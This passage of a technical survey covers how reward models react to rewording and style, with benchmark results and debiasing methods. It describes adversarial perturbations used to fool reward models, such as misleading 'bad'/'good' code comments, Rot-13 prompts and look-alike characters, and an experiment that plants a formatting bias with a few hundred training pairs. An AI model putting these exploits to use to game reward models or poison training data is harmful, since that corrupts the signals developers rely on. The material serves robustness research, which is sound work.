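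The same method could also help explain why the rewrites scored higher than the experts' own questions. GPT-4o would reword each expert question into machine style and then back into the experts' style. The final version would keep the original's passage and roughly its style, but add GPT-4o's polish. If it scored higher than the original, polish would probably explain at least part of the gap.

### How the railway version could go wrong

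The most obvious danger is using expert examples in only one direction. Suppose the first prompt includes ten expert questions, while the return prompt just asks GPT-4o to make the question sound machine-written. Besides the tone of the expert questions, GPT-4o could copy their length or level of detail, describe a specific incident as they do, or borrow a technical term.

The incidental changes would then differ between the two directions, which breaks the second assumption. If they add 3 points in the first rewrite and 1 point in the second, the human-sounding version will score 2 points higher even if its style has no effect. Using the same instructions and the same number of examples in both directions would reduce this problem. Repeating the experiment with different examples would show how much the result depends on them.

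Matching the prompts cannot completely remove the problem. *Compared to What?* (2026), a paper on experiments that edit prompts, points out that any change to a text combines the intended change with the particular words that express it. In the railway case, the experiment would measure the effect of imitating these FAQs instead of these synthetic questions.

The first assumption could fail too. A reward model may penalise an incomplete sentence heavily in a formal question but hardly at all in a conversational one. The effect of tidying on the score would then depend on the style, and subtracting one score from the other would not remove that effect.

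Changes in meaning are harder to notice. If the first rewrite changes what a question asks, GPT-4o can't recover the original meaning in the second, so both rewrites ask the altered question. The change then drops out of the style effect but remains in the effect of being rewritten, where it could be mistaken for tidying. Comparing the answers to all three versions would reveal it.

Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o often answered texts phrased as questions instead of rewriting them, so they added an instruction not to answer. The railway prompt already included such an instruction, and the return prompt would need one too.

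### Similar controls in other studies

No published study appears to have applied double rewriting to human-likeness. The closest use of the method is in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), which studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model exaggerated one of these features in an answer, then rewrote the result to remove it. Four reward models scored both rewrites. One of them is based on Gemma-2-27B, as is the Skywork model in the railway study.

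Even when both versions of an answer had been through the rewriter, the reward models tested still preferred list formatting in 89.5% of comparisons and wordier answers in 60.1%, where 50% would mean no preference. Reward models can therefore respond to style, but the wordier answers may also have contained extra information. In the researchers' example, the wordier version of a sentence on the benefits of exercise adds a recommended 30 minutes a day and a mention of the stress hormone cortisol.

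*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as reviewers of scientific papers, using a design that avoids the second pass. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each of 504 papers once in each of two opposite styles, so neither version had an extra round of polish. Six language models then scored both versions. All six gave the higher score to confident wording more often than to cautious wording, by ratios from 1.3 to 7.0. Vocabulary and sentence patterns typical of native or non-native English writers made no significant difference.

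They also scored the original papers. All six reviewers scored the cautious versions below the originals, but only two scored the confident versions significantly above them. Hedging expressions such as "appears" rose from 1.5 per thousand words in the originals to 13.6 in the cautious versions, but fell only to 0.8 in the confident ones. The confidence effect seems to come more from reviewers penalising heavy hedging than from them rewarding confidence.

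The railway questions would suit this design well. GPT-4o could reword each synthetic question twice, once with expert examples and once with examples from the generator that wrote the question. If the two versions scored about the same and both scored higher than the original, tidying would probably explain the increase. The two prompts would need to match except for their examples, and someone would need to check that the rewrites kept the original meaning.

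Machine translation can also reword a text without asking for a particular style. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) describes translating sentences from language models into Japanese and back, which keeps most of the meaning but replaces the wording. The researchers did this to find the expressions that the models had used instead of available alternatives. They did not measure reward scores, but a round trip through Japanese could be another control for the effect of rewording alone.

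Two studies suggest that people do not necessarily prefer human-like writing. *HumT DumT* (2025) measured how human-like the tone of responses was in existing preference data and found that people preferred the less human-like responses overall. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 annotators compared AI-written answers with real answers from an online platform. They judged the answers that a model wrote directly to be less human-like in 93.3% of comparisons, yet preferred them in 60.4%.

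Neither study compared reworded versions of the same text, so differences in content may explain some of these preferences. The preferences are also for answers rather than questions. But if reward models have learned a similar preference, a railway question reworded back into machine style could well score higher than the human-sounding version.

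## Testing reward models with reworded inputs

The railway study reworded one kind of text in one way. Other researchers have reworded reward model benchmarks, where each item has a known better answer. If a reward model ranks two answers correctly, then reverses them after a change that preserves their content, the new wording must have caused the reversal.

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered the items of RewardBench in 28 ways and measured the accuracy of ten reward models before and after. They picked the models from the top of the RewardBench rankings in December 2024. Seven output a score, and three are generative models that name the better of two answers. One of the seven is a later version of the Skywork model from the railway study.

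### How the benchmark alters its items

Some alterations follow a fixed template, which guarantees that the meaning stays the same. For example, one puts ten quotation marks on each side of the text, and another adds spaces around punctuation. A third encodes the prompt in Rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places, and adds an explanation of the cipher for the reward model.

Other alterations imitate the noise of real use. They include typos, a dropped word, text converted to speech and transcribed back, and characters from other alphabets that look identical to Latin letters. This group also includes ordinary paraphrases of both the prompt and the answers, written by Llama-3-70B. The researchers checked a few of these by hand but cannot guarantee that every paraphrase kept the original meaning.

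The remaining alterations target code, mathematics or safety. In RewardBench's mathematics items, the correct solution always gives its final answer in a LaTeX box, and the incorrect one always gives it under an "Answer" heading. A reward model could score well by recognising the box, so the researchers swapped the two formats.

The tests mostly measured rankings because few alterations leave an answer's quality completely unchanged. An answer wrapped in twenty quotation marks is arguably slightly worse, so a lower score would be fair. But if two answers are both wrapped in the quotation marks, the better one should still score higher.

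### How far accuracy falls

The table shows the percentage accuracy of three of the ten models before and after some of the alterations. Guessing would score 50%. The starting figures vary because each alteration applies to a different subset of items.

| Alteration | Skywork-Gemma, 27B | Skywork-Llama, 8B | Skywork-Critic, 70B (generative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around the text | 79 → 77 | 91 → 92 | 95 → 95 |
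| Typos from neighbouring keys | 83 → 66 | 91 → 87 | 92 → 90 |
| Paraphrase | 83 → 68 | 91 → 75 | 92 → 82 |
| Translation into Spanish and back, five times | 83 → 70 | 90 → 75 | 92 → 79 |
| Look-alike characters | 83 → 63 | 90 → 59 | 92 → 59 |
| Prompt in Rot-13 | 79 → 60 | 91 → 66 | 95 → 86 |
| Answer formats swapped (mathematics) | 91 → 71 | 95 → 73 | 97 → 83 |
| Correct code labelled "bad", incorrect code "good" | 80 → 39 | 93 → 22 | 99 → 42 |
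| Each program followed by the other one | 80 → 49 | 93 → 15 | 99 → 49 |

Accuracy fell below 50% mainly under the adversarial alterations. In the labelling test, the researchers added the comment "bad" after every line of the correct program and "good" after every line of the incorrect one. Comments don't affect what a program does, yet eight of the ten models then chose the incorrect program more often than not. When both programs had the comment "bad", the 8B and 70B models in the table kept their original accuracy, but the 27B model fell to 60%.

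A dataset that mixes original and rewritten questions carries the same risk as the labelling test, because only some of its texts have the superficial feature.

Paraphrasing is much less contrived, but these three models still lost 10 to 16 percentage points on paraphrased inputs. Llama-3-70B was instructed to paraphrase each text "while maintaining the style", so the loss occurred without any deliberate change of style. Changes in content may explain some of it, because some RewardBench items depend on a subtle mistake in the worse answer, which a paraphrase could easily blur or correct.

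The models' ranking also changed. The reward model with the highest accuracy on the original items lost its lead under 18 of the 28 alterations. Someone who chooses the top model on a leaderboard to filter data may therefore not get the best one for text worded differently from the benchmark.

### Training a model to score paraphrases alike

Wu and colleagues also tried to repair the problem. They trained a reward model on the human ratings in HelpSteer2 and had Llama-3-70B paraphrase every answer in the training set. For a prompt x, an answer y with rating s, and a paraphrased answer y′, the loss is:

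loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + α (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

The first term is ordinary regression on the human rating. The second penalises any gap between the scores of the answer and its paraphrase, and α, set to 10, controls the strength of the penalty. Suppose the rating is 3, and the model gives the original 3.2 and the paraphrase 2.7. The first term is 0.04 and the second is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5, so nearly all of the loss comes from the gap. The first term is still necessary, because without it a model could minimise the loss by giving every text the same score, regardless of quality.

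For comparison, they trained a second model that treated the paraphrases as extra training examples with the same ratings. Its loss in this example would be 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13, which encourages consistency much less than the first model's loss.

| RewardBench category | Standard training | Paraphrases as extra data | Consistency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 93.0 → 80.8 | 90.5 → 82.6 |
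| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 54.1 | 67.5 → 54.6 | 66.4 → 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 79.8 → 72.6 | 78.9 → 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 | 85.2 → 67.0 | 84.9 → 69.1 |

The figures are accuracies before and after alteration, averaged over all the alterations that apply. On Chat Hard, which contains conversations with subtle differences between the answers, the penalty reduced the drop in accuracy from 16.6 points to 8.7. The paper's abstract describes this as roughly halving the degradation. More than half of the reduction came from lower accuracy on the original items, which fell by 4.2 points, while accuracy on the altered items rose by 3.6. In the Safety category, the standard model remained the most accurate after alteration.

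The penalty worked surprisingly well against alterations not covered in training, such as typos and irrelevant text. Its effect on paraphrases was uneven. The drop from paraphrasing shrank from 5.0 points to 1.4 on Chat and from 11.8 to 3.9 on Safety, but it barely changed on Chat Hard (6.6 to 6.4) and grew slightly on Reasoning (4.9 to 5.5). If paraphrasing removed some of the subtle differences in Chat Hard, no training method could recover them.

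To see whether the more consistent model was also more useful, the researchers had a chatbot write 64 answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. They also fine-tuned the chatbot on answers selected this way. Llama-3-70B then compared the results with those from the standard reward model, and the consistent model's results won up to 59% of the comparisons.

Language models used as judges tend to favour long answers, so the researchers repeated the comparison on pairs whose lengths differed by at most three tokens. The consistent model won 58% and 57% of these in the two tests that picked the best of 64 answers, and 52% in the fine-tuning test. Each percentage comes from only 100 to 250 pairs, so 52% is indistinguishable from a draw. The judge, Llama-3-70B, also wrote the training paraphrases, so a judge from another model family would have made the result more convincing.

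This training might not help much with the railway questions. Its paraphrases were meant to keep the style of the original, so the model learned to give similar scores to different wordings within a style. A data maker who wants a question to score the same whether it is written as a search phrase or an FAQ question would probably need training pairs that differ in that way.

### Rewording the prompt and keeping the answer

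The paraphrase test in reWordBench changed prompts and answers together, so its results do not show which change mattered. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), a study mainly about selecting data across prompts, changed only the prompts. Qwen3-8B wrote three paraphrases of each prompt in the HelpSteer2 validation set, and seven reward models scored the original answers with each version of the prompt.

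The scores barely moved. The researchers calculated a reliability for each model:

reliability = 1 − (variance of an answer's score across the three paraphrases ÷ total variance of the scores)

A reliability of 1 would mean that the wording of the prompt had no effect on the scores. The seven models had reliabilities between 0.95 and 0.99, so at most about 5% of the variation in their scores came from the choice of paraphrase. On average, a paraphrase moved an answer's score up or down by 0.12 to 0.23 standard deviations, depending on the model.

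These reward models' scores depend strongly on what a prompt asks for and only weakly on how it is phrased. Pairing an answer with a random wrong prompt lowered its score by 1.09 to 3.65 standard deviations, and pairing it with a prompt on a related task lowered it by 1.08 to 2.55.

The paraphrases seem to have been good enough for this test. A separate language model judged that 90% of them preserved the task, and excluding the rest changed the average shifts by no more than 0.016 standard deviations. About a tenth of the prompts, mostly long ones, dropped out because Qwen3-8B failed to produce a valid paraphrase, so the result is less certain for long prompts.

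This stability does not conflict with the railway experiment, where rewording a question raised its score sharply. Shahgir and colleagues' scoring template presented the question as the assistant's reply, so the reward model was scoring a reworded answer.

Training on preference pairs may lead reward models to treat prompts and answers differently. The models compare two answers to the same prompt, so they can use any difference in wording between the answers but never have to rank one phrasing of a prompt above another.

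Both paraphrase tests included two 8B reward models, Skywork-Llama and URM. Their reliabilities were 0.95 and 0.97 when only the prompt changed, but their accuracy fell from 91% to 75% and from 85% to 73% when both the prompt and the answers changed. Reliability and accuracy are not directly comparable, and the studies used different items and paraphrasing models. Still, the results are consistent with rewording the answers causing most of the drop in accuracy. The consistency training result also fits this explanation, since the training used only paraphrased answers and still removed most of the paraphrase loss on Chat and Safety.

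A direct check would be to reword the request in the railway template without changing the questions. The results in Poolwise suggest that the scores would change little if the new request had the same meaning. Larger changes to a prompt can have a much greater effect. In the Rot-13 test, one 8B model's accuracy fell from 92% to 28%, even though every answer was left unchanged.

*RMGAP* also rewords prompts around fixed answers, but with a much stricter measure. Each item has four answers in different styles, each paired with a prompt for that style. On the topic of armed robbery, for example, one prompt is for a precise legal definition and another is for an explanation for teenagers at a community workshop. Language models then wrote two paraphrases of each prompt. A reward model counts as consistent only if it ranks the four answers in the same order for all three versions of the prompt.

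Four answers have 24 possible orders, and swapping the two worst counts as a failure just as swapping the best and the worst does. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations could easily swap two answers with similar scores. A reward model could therefore have very stable scores by the measure in Poolwise and still often fail this test.

The researchers found that models that output a score tended to combine accuracy and consistency better than generative ones. No model of either type was especially accurate. The best accuracy was 69.97% on pairs, where guessing would give 50%, and 49.27% when choosing one answer from four, where guessing would give 25%. So adding a description of the desired style to a scoring template may help less than a data maker would hope.

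### Rewording answers without losing accuracy

Paraphrasing answers does not always lower a reward model's accuracy. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) paired generally good answers, one that meets a particular user's needs and one that neglects them. Because one language model had written both, they worried that reward models might tell the two apart by some habit of phrasing. So they had a different model, Qwen2.5-32B, rewrite every answer with new vocabulary and sentence structure.

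| Reward model | Original answers (%) | Paraphrased answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, 1B | 67.2 | 66.5 |
| Skywork-V2, 3B | 65.8 | 63.7 |
| Skywork-V2, 8B | 62.0 | 62.8 |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 59.5 | 58.3 |
| InternLM2, 7B | 68.0 | 67.1 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 59.7 | 60.0 |

No model's accuracy changed by more than 2.1 points, which is within the margin of error of about 3 points. Better reward models cannot fully explain why these changes are smaller than those on reWordBench, because InternLM2-20B was in both tests and its accuracy fell from 88% to 80% on reWordBench's paraphrases.

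The test items probably matter more. The two answers in each of Ma and colleagues' pairs cover different points, and that difference should remain after paraphrasing more reliably than a single subtle error would. Accuracy was also much lower to begin with, so it had less room to fall. However, the test's starting accuracy for the 8B Skywork model is 62.0%, while the same model averages 68.5% in the benchmark's main results, and the paper does not explain the difference.

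### Why lower accuracy is not evidence of a preference

Accuracy and average score can change independently. In the earlier example of two questions about injury records, rewriting raised both scores by 4 points and left the ranking correct, so accuracy would not have changed. Accuracy can also change while the average stays the same. Suppose the better of two answers scores 3 and the worse scores 1. If a rewrite changes those scores to 1.5 and 2.5, the ranking becomes wrong, but the average is still 2.

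The railway experiment found a rise in scores, whereas these benchmarks mostly measure accuracy. The accuracy losses in reWordBench make the railway result more plausible because they show that wording can affect a reward model's scores, but they do not show that human-sounding text scores higher. None of the 28 alterations is designed to make text sound more human, except possibly those that add typos. The steady accuracy in Personalized RewardBench does not rule out a preference for human-sounding text, since paraphrasing could have raised or lowered all the scores together.

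When Wu and colleagues swapped the answer formats in the mathematics items, correct solutions lost points and incorrect ones gained them, which suggests that the models had learned to favour the boxed format. They also found that some alterations changed the scores drastically but hardly affected ranking accuracy. Such changes are a problem for anyone who filters data with a fixed score threshold, and a benchmark of ranking accuracy would not reveal them.

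## Which stylistic features reward models respond to, and whether the response can be removed

Few people who make training data have to score text in Rot-13 or code with "bad" after every line. Features that often accompany preferred answers in the training pairs matter more in ordinary text, because rewarding them lowers the loss. Researchers call a reward model's reliance on such features shortcut learning.

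A reward model can turn a mild preference in its training data into a strict ranking. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier research on open preference datasets in which the longer answer was preferred in 56% to 63% of pairs. Suppose the figure is 60% and a reward model can tell the answers apart only by length. The Bradley–Terry loss is then lowest when the longer answer scores about 0.4 points higher, because sigmoid(0.4) is about 0.6. The model predicts the preference rate correctly, but a filter that keeps the higher-scoring answer would keep the longer one in every pair instead of 60% of them.

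### Lists, bold text, links and emojis

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) traces formatting preferences from the data into the reward models, starting with counts of formats in several preference datasets. In about 50,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two chatbots' answers, 38.8% of preferred answers contained a list, compared with 31.7% of the others, and 7.6% contained bold text, compared with 4.5%. The gap in bold text was much wider in the AlpacaEval data, where GPT-4 was the judge. There, 42.8% of the answers GPT-4 preferred contained bold text, compared with 16.8% of those it rejected.

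Better answers may use more formatting, so these counts cannot show that anyone liked the formatting itself. To test this, the researchers took answers that contained a format, removed it, and had reward models and judges compare the two versions. The table shows how often each one chose the formatted version across 200 pairs per format. Ties count as half, and 50% would mean no preference.

| Model | Bold (%) | List (%) | Emoji (%) | Exclamation mark (%) | Link (%) |
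|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (LLM judge) | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 | 87.3 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 | 64.5 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 62.0 |
| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 | 27.0 |

FsfairX's preferences match its training data for every feature. Bold text, lists and links were slightly more common in the preferred answers, while emojis and exclamation marks were slightly more common in the rejected ones. Some differences were tiny. For example, emojis appeared in 0.49% of preferred answers and 0.61% of rejected ones, yet FsfairX chose the version with emojis only 15% of the time.

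OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX trained further on data designed to remove several other biases. It has a weaker preference for bold text than FsfairX but a stronger one for lists.

The researchers also planted a bias. They removed all answers with bold text or lists from a training set of GPT-4 ratings, then added a few pairs of answers that were identical except that the preferred one had bold text or a list. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, at most about 500 pairs, the reward model's preference for bold text rose from 57.5% to 88.0%. For lists, pairs making up 0.14% of the data raised the preference from 51.0% to 71.5%.

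A small number of pairs can have this effect because the two answers in each pair differ only in format, so the model can reduce its loss on them only by rewarding the format. The rest of the dataset contained no counterexamples. Natural preference data are messier, but the experiment suggests that a style can affect the scores even if it is uncommon in the training pairs.

### Length can count against an answer

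Developers have known for years that reward models tend to favor longer responses, but some newer models favor shorter ones. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models: three from Skywork's second generation, one from the RewardBench 2 team at the Allen Institute for AI, and a 2023 model built on DeBERTa, an older kind of language model.

For each problem in GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B wrote a correct and an incorrect solution of similar length, averaging 171 and 184 words. It then expanded the correct one to about 477 words. A reward model that ignores length should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct one is expanded. The last column shows the effect of a repair described later in this section.

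| Reward model | Correct solution short (%) | Correct solution long (%) | Long, after the repair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen, 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen, 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| Allen Institute Llama, 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama, 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

The DeBERTa model could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when they had similar lengths. It did well on the long version only because the correct solution was longer. The four newer models lost between 7.5 and 25 points when the correct solution was long. Fein and colleagues think the models' developers overcorrected when they curated training data to discourage wordiness. Some of the loss may be justified, because a fairly small language model wrote the expansion and could have made a mistake in the additional 300 words.

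The penalty may also be specific to padded mathematics. Across the varied prompts of RewardBench 2, the same four models still tended to score longer answers higher, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. Longer answers may often be better on those prompts, so the correlations do not prove the old bias toward length.

All five models penalised expressions of doubt. When a correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy at choosing it over a plainly stated wrong answer fell by 22.6 points on average.

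Results for the railway questions from one reward model may therefore not carry over to another. Rewording a search phrase as an FAQ question makes it longer, and the extra length could raise its score under one reward model and lower it under another.

### Measuring sensitivity to a language model's style

Human-sounding wording is harder to count than bold text. Fein and colleagues studied a similarly diffuse feature, which is how much a text resembles the writing of a particular language model. Their measure uses the probability that a language model assigns to a text. For a response y to a prompt x, and a language model m:

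s_m = log-probability of y given x under m ÷ number of bytes in y

Δ_m = s_m − median of s over the other language models in the panel

The subtraction is necessary because a plain, common sentence is likely under every language model. Suppose Qwen2.5-7B gives a response a value of −0.50 and the median of the other models is −0.60. The difference of +0.10 means the text is more predictable under Qwen2.5-7B than is typical for the other models, so its style is closer to Qwen2.5-7B's than to theirs.

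The panel had ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The researchers applied the measure to 4,800 responses written by 24 language models, two for each of 2,400 real user prompts. They calculated the rank correlation between Δ_m and each reward model's scores. The table shows half of the panel, and its last column gives the average size of the correlation over all ten.

| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-2-7B | Average size, all ten |
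|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.13 | −0.23 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Skywork-Qwen, 0.6B | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.05 | −0.12 | 0.12 |
| Skywork-Qwen, 8B | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.06 | −0.01 | −0.12 | 0.09 |
| Allen Institute Llama, 8B | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.06 | −0.12 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Skywork-Llama, 8B | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.05 | −0.21 | 0.11 |

Squaring a rank correlation roughly estimates how much of the variation in the score rankings is associated with the style measure. The average correlation of about 0.1 corresponds to 1%. Each reward model also had at least one correlation between roughly 0.2 and 0.4 in size, which the researchers translate into 4% to 16%. The largest, 0.37, corresponds to about 14%.

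These correlations do not prove that style caused the scores. Qwen2.5-7B may be better than the rest of the panel at predicting good answers, in which case a reward model that measured only quality would show the same pattern. The calculation also pools all 2,400 prompts, although scores for different prompts have no common baseline. For example, if Qwen2.5-7B is relatively good at predicting answers to coding questions and a reward model tends to give coding answers high scores, the two would correlate even if style had no influence. Fein and colleagues repeated the analysis with other panels and other ways of normalising the probabilities, and the correlations remained significant. None of these checks compared responses to the same prompt, which would have removed the problem of pooling.

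### Do reward models favour their own family?

A preference for their own model family cannot explain which styles the reward models scored highly. All five responded most positively to the style of Qwen2.5-7B, including the two built on Llama and the one built on DeBERTa. The smallest Skywork model was built on Qwen3-0.6B, but its scores correlated slightly negatively (−0.05) with the style of that base model.

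According to Fein and colleagues, Malik and colleagues found that reward models ranked responses from their own base model's lineage slightly higher on average.

The family relationship had a larger effect in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained one chatbot with 17 reward models. The chatbot performed considerably worse when the reward model was built from a different starting model than its own, even if that reward model scored among the best on RewardBench 2. Style sensitivity could be part of the reason, though the experiment did not isolate it. When 113 reward models instead picked the best of 16 finished answers, their RewardBench 2 scores predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.87. Filtering data is closer to picking finished answers than to reinforcement learning.

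In the railway experiment, questions scored higher when rewritten to sound more human. This is compatible with a preference for text from related language models, which gives little reason to expect either version to score higher. GPT-4o wrote both the originals and the rewrites, and neither reward model is related to it. Nemotron was built on Llama and Skywork on Gemma.

The rewrites were machine-written text in a human style, and they outscored the experts' own questions. This is what one would expect if reward models generally give machine-written text higher scores. A reward model may both score the conversational wording of an FAQ more highly and score a machine's version of that wording above a person's.

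Some preference data could teach reward models to favor machine polish in general. A dataset published by Skywork includes a collection called magpie_ultra. According to Wang and colleagues in *Patterning in Practice*, an instruction-tuned language model wrote the collection's preferred answers and a base model, which has not had that training, wrote the rejected ones. A reward model can reduce its loss on these pairs by scoring fluent chatbot prose above rougher text. This could also lower its score for an expert's question that trails off in an ellipsis.

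Fein and colleagues' measure could test part of this explanation. Running the panel on the railway questions would show whether the rewrites had moved towards a style that reward models seem to favour, such as that of Qwen2.5-7B. The measure could not show how closely the rewrites resemble GPT-4o's own style, because that requires GPT-4o's token probabilities, which outside researchers do not have.

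### Deleting the data or adding a second score

The most obvious fix is to delete every training pair that contains the unwanted feature. Zhang and colleagues tried this with bold text and lists, which removed 57% of their pairs. The reward model's preference for these formats almost vanished, falling from 89.0% to 49.0% for bold text and from 92.5% to 52.5% for lists. But its accuracy on RewardBench's Chat Hard category also fell, from 71.4% to 64.4%.

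A reward model that produces two scores, one for quality and one for format, worked better. It is trained so that the sum of the two predicts people's preferences. A penalty during training discourages correlation between the quality score and the number of bold words or list items, and encourages that correlation for the format score. The developer can then discard the format score. The best version that treated both formats reduced the preferences to 50.5% and 53.0%, with Chat Hard accuracy at 72.8%.

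This repair needs a rule that counts the feature. Counting list items is easy, but no simple rule counts how human a question sounds.

### Projecting out a direction

Fein and colleagues used a method that needs examples of the feature but no counting rule and no retraining. Before a reward model outputs a score, it represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations of the long correct solutions, subtracted the average for the short ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that represents wordiness. They then removed that direction from the activations h of every new text:

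h_new = h − (p · h) p

In a toy model with two activations, let h be (3, 4), let p be (1, 0), and let the score be the sum of the activations. Projecting out p changes h to (0, 4), so the score drops from 7 to 4. Two texts that differ only in the first activation would now score the same.

As the last column of the mathematics table shows, the DeBERTa model lost its preference for long solutions, and three of the four newer models recovered most of what they had lost. The improvement for Skywork-Llama was not statistically significant. A similar direction for expressed doubt reduced the average penalty on hedged answers from 22.6 points to almost zero.

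Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only slightly after the length repair, from 70.1% to 69.3%, and did not change after the repair for doubt. The practical benefit was modest. When the reward models picked the best of 64 solutions to new GSM8K problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, and all of that gain came from the DeBERTa model.

The researchers also compared projection with an earlier correction that models the relationship between length and score across all prompts together. On a set of general requests, the earlier method reduced the overall correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the correlation was still 0.116, no lower than before the correction. Projection reduced it to 0.035. A developer choosing a correction therefore needs to know whether the filter will compare answers to the same prompt or answers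 to different prompts.

Fein and colleagues argue that projection cannot work for model style, because the signal is mixed up with content and comes from several sources that vary with the prompt. They did not report trying it. Their evidence is a test of how well a linear classifier can recognise each feature from the activations, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Style scored between 0.66 and 0.85 and length between 0.84 and 1.00, so style is less clearly marked. But removing a single direction lowered the style scores to between 0.53 and 0.62, which is at least as complete a removal as for length (0.51 to 0.77). Their claim is plausible, but the test does not support it strongly.

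Someone could apply the method to the railway questions by subtracting the average activations of the originals from those of the rewrites to get a direction. That direction would also reflect the tidying that comes with any rewrite, so it would be better to compute it from pairs of rewrites in the two styles. If useful questions tend to sound natural, removing the direction would also remove some information about quality.

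### Changing how much each training pair counts

Two methods from 2026, patterning (Wang and colleagues) and the method in *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues), change the training instead. Both keep the existing preference pairs but raise or lower the weight of some of them in the loss.

Both teams tested their reward models on RM-Bench, a benchmark in which each correct and incorrect answer appears in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. In Easy comparisons the correct answer has the more elaborate style, in Normal ones the styles match, and in Hard ones the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style. A Hard comparison is similar to choosing between a plain but specific railway question and a vague one that GPT-4o has reworded.

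| Reward model and training | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) | RewardBench 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 77.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, patterning with 3 targets | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 76.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, patterning with 15 targets | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1 | 78.2 | 50.0 | 66.1 |
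| Qwen3-8B, ordinary | 90.3 | 76.6 | 49.8 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4 | 78.0 | 54.4 | 68.0 |

Random guessing would score 50% in the first three columns. All three ordinary reward models scored below that on Hard comparisons, Qwen3-8B only slightly. The other two picked the response with the richer style more often than the one with the better content.

**Patterning.** Wang and colleagues first trained an ordinary reward model on Skywork's preference data. For each of the 74,508 training pairs, they then estimated how a little more weight on that pair would change the loss on each RM-Bench split. To do this, they sampled many slightly altered copies of the trained model and recorded which losses rose and fell together:

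susceptibility = −covariance(loss on the split, loss on the pair − average training loss)

If the copies that do well on a pair also tend to do well on Hard comparisons, the covariance is positive and the susceptibility negative, so more weight on that pair should lower the Hard loss. The researchers set a target of higher loss on Easy and lower loss on Normal and Hard, then solved for the smallest change in pair weights that pushed the model toward this target. About 5% of pairs received a negative weight, and for these they swapped the preferred and rejected answers. They then trained a new reward model with the new weights.

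Accuracy on Hard comparisons rose by 14.2 points and accuracy on Easy ones fell by 14.0. The new model relies less on style, which helps when style is misleading and hurts when it is a useful clue. The model does not seem to be better at recognising good content, since Normal accuracy, which depends least on style, fell slightly.

The method also unexpectedly lowered Easy accuracy on harmless requests that a chatbot should answer, from 96.3% to 52.2%. The researchers traced most of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which people had preferred a full answer to a short refusal. Patterning had reduced the weight of these pairs, partly because the preferred answer was much longer. Resetting their weights to 1 reduced the drop from 44.1 points to 13.3. Setting separate targets for each type of task, 15 in all, almost eliminated the drop but lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 4.3 points.

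Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips, and each new target needs a full retraining. Developers can reuse the weights for other models to some extent. Weights calculated for Gemma 2 9B improved Hard accuracy by 16.0 points on the 2B version and 13.6 on the 27B version, but by only 2.8 on Llama 3.1 8B. Both the targets and the main test came from RM-Bench, so the gains may be smaller for styles it does not include.

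**DynaCF.** The name stands for dynamic counterfactual sensitivity. Before training, simple rules create plainer variants of each preferred answer, for example by removing headings, repetition or flattering phrases. During training, the current reward model scores the preferred answer, its variants and the rejected answer. The pair's weight is:

weight = max(0.1, 1 − sensitivity)

The sensitivity is the average change in the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one, plus a penalty if a variant scores below the rejected answer. If the preferred answer leads by 0.8 points and its only variant leads by 0.5, the sensitivity is 0.3, so the pair gets a weight of 0.7. A pair whose lead barely depends on presentation keeps nearly its full weight.

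Liu and colleagues use the variants only as probes. Also training on them as extra preference pairs lowered the 4B model's overall RM-Bench accuracy from 73.1% to 72.6% or 71.8%, depending on the weight given to those pairs. The timing of the sensitivity calculations had a larger effect. Calculating them once, before training, gave a Hard accuracy of 38.5%, below the 41.3% of ordinary training, because the model had not yet learned the shortcuts that the probes are meant to detect.

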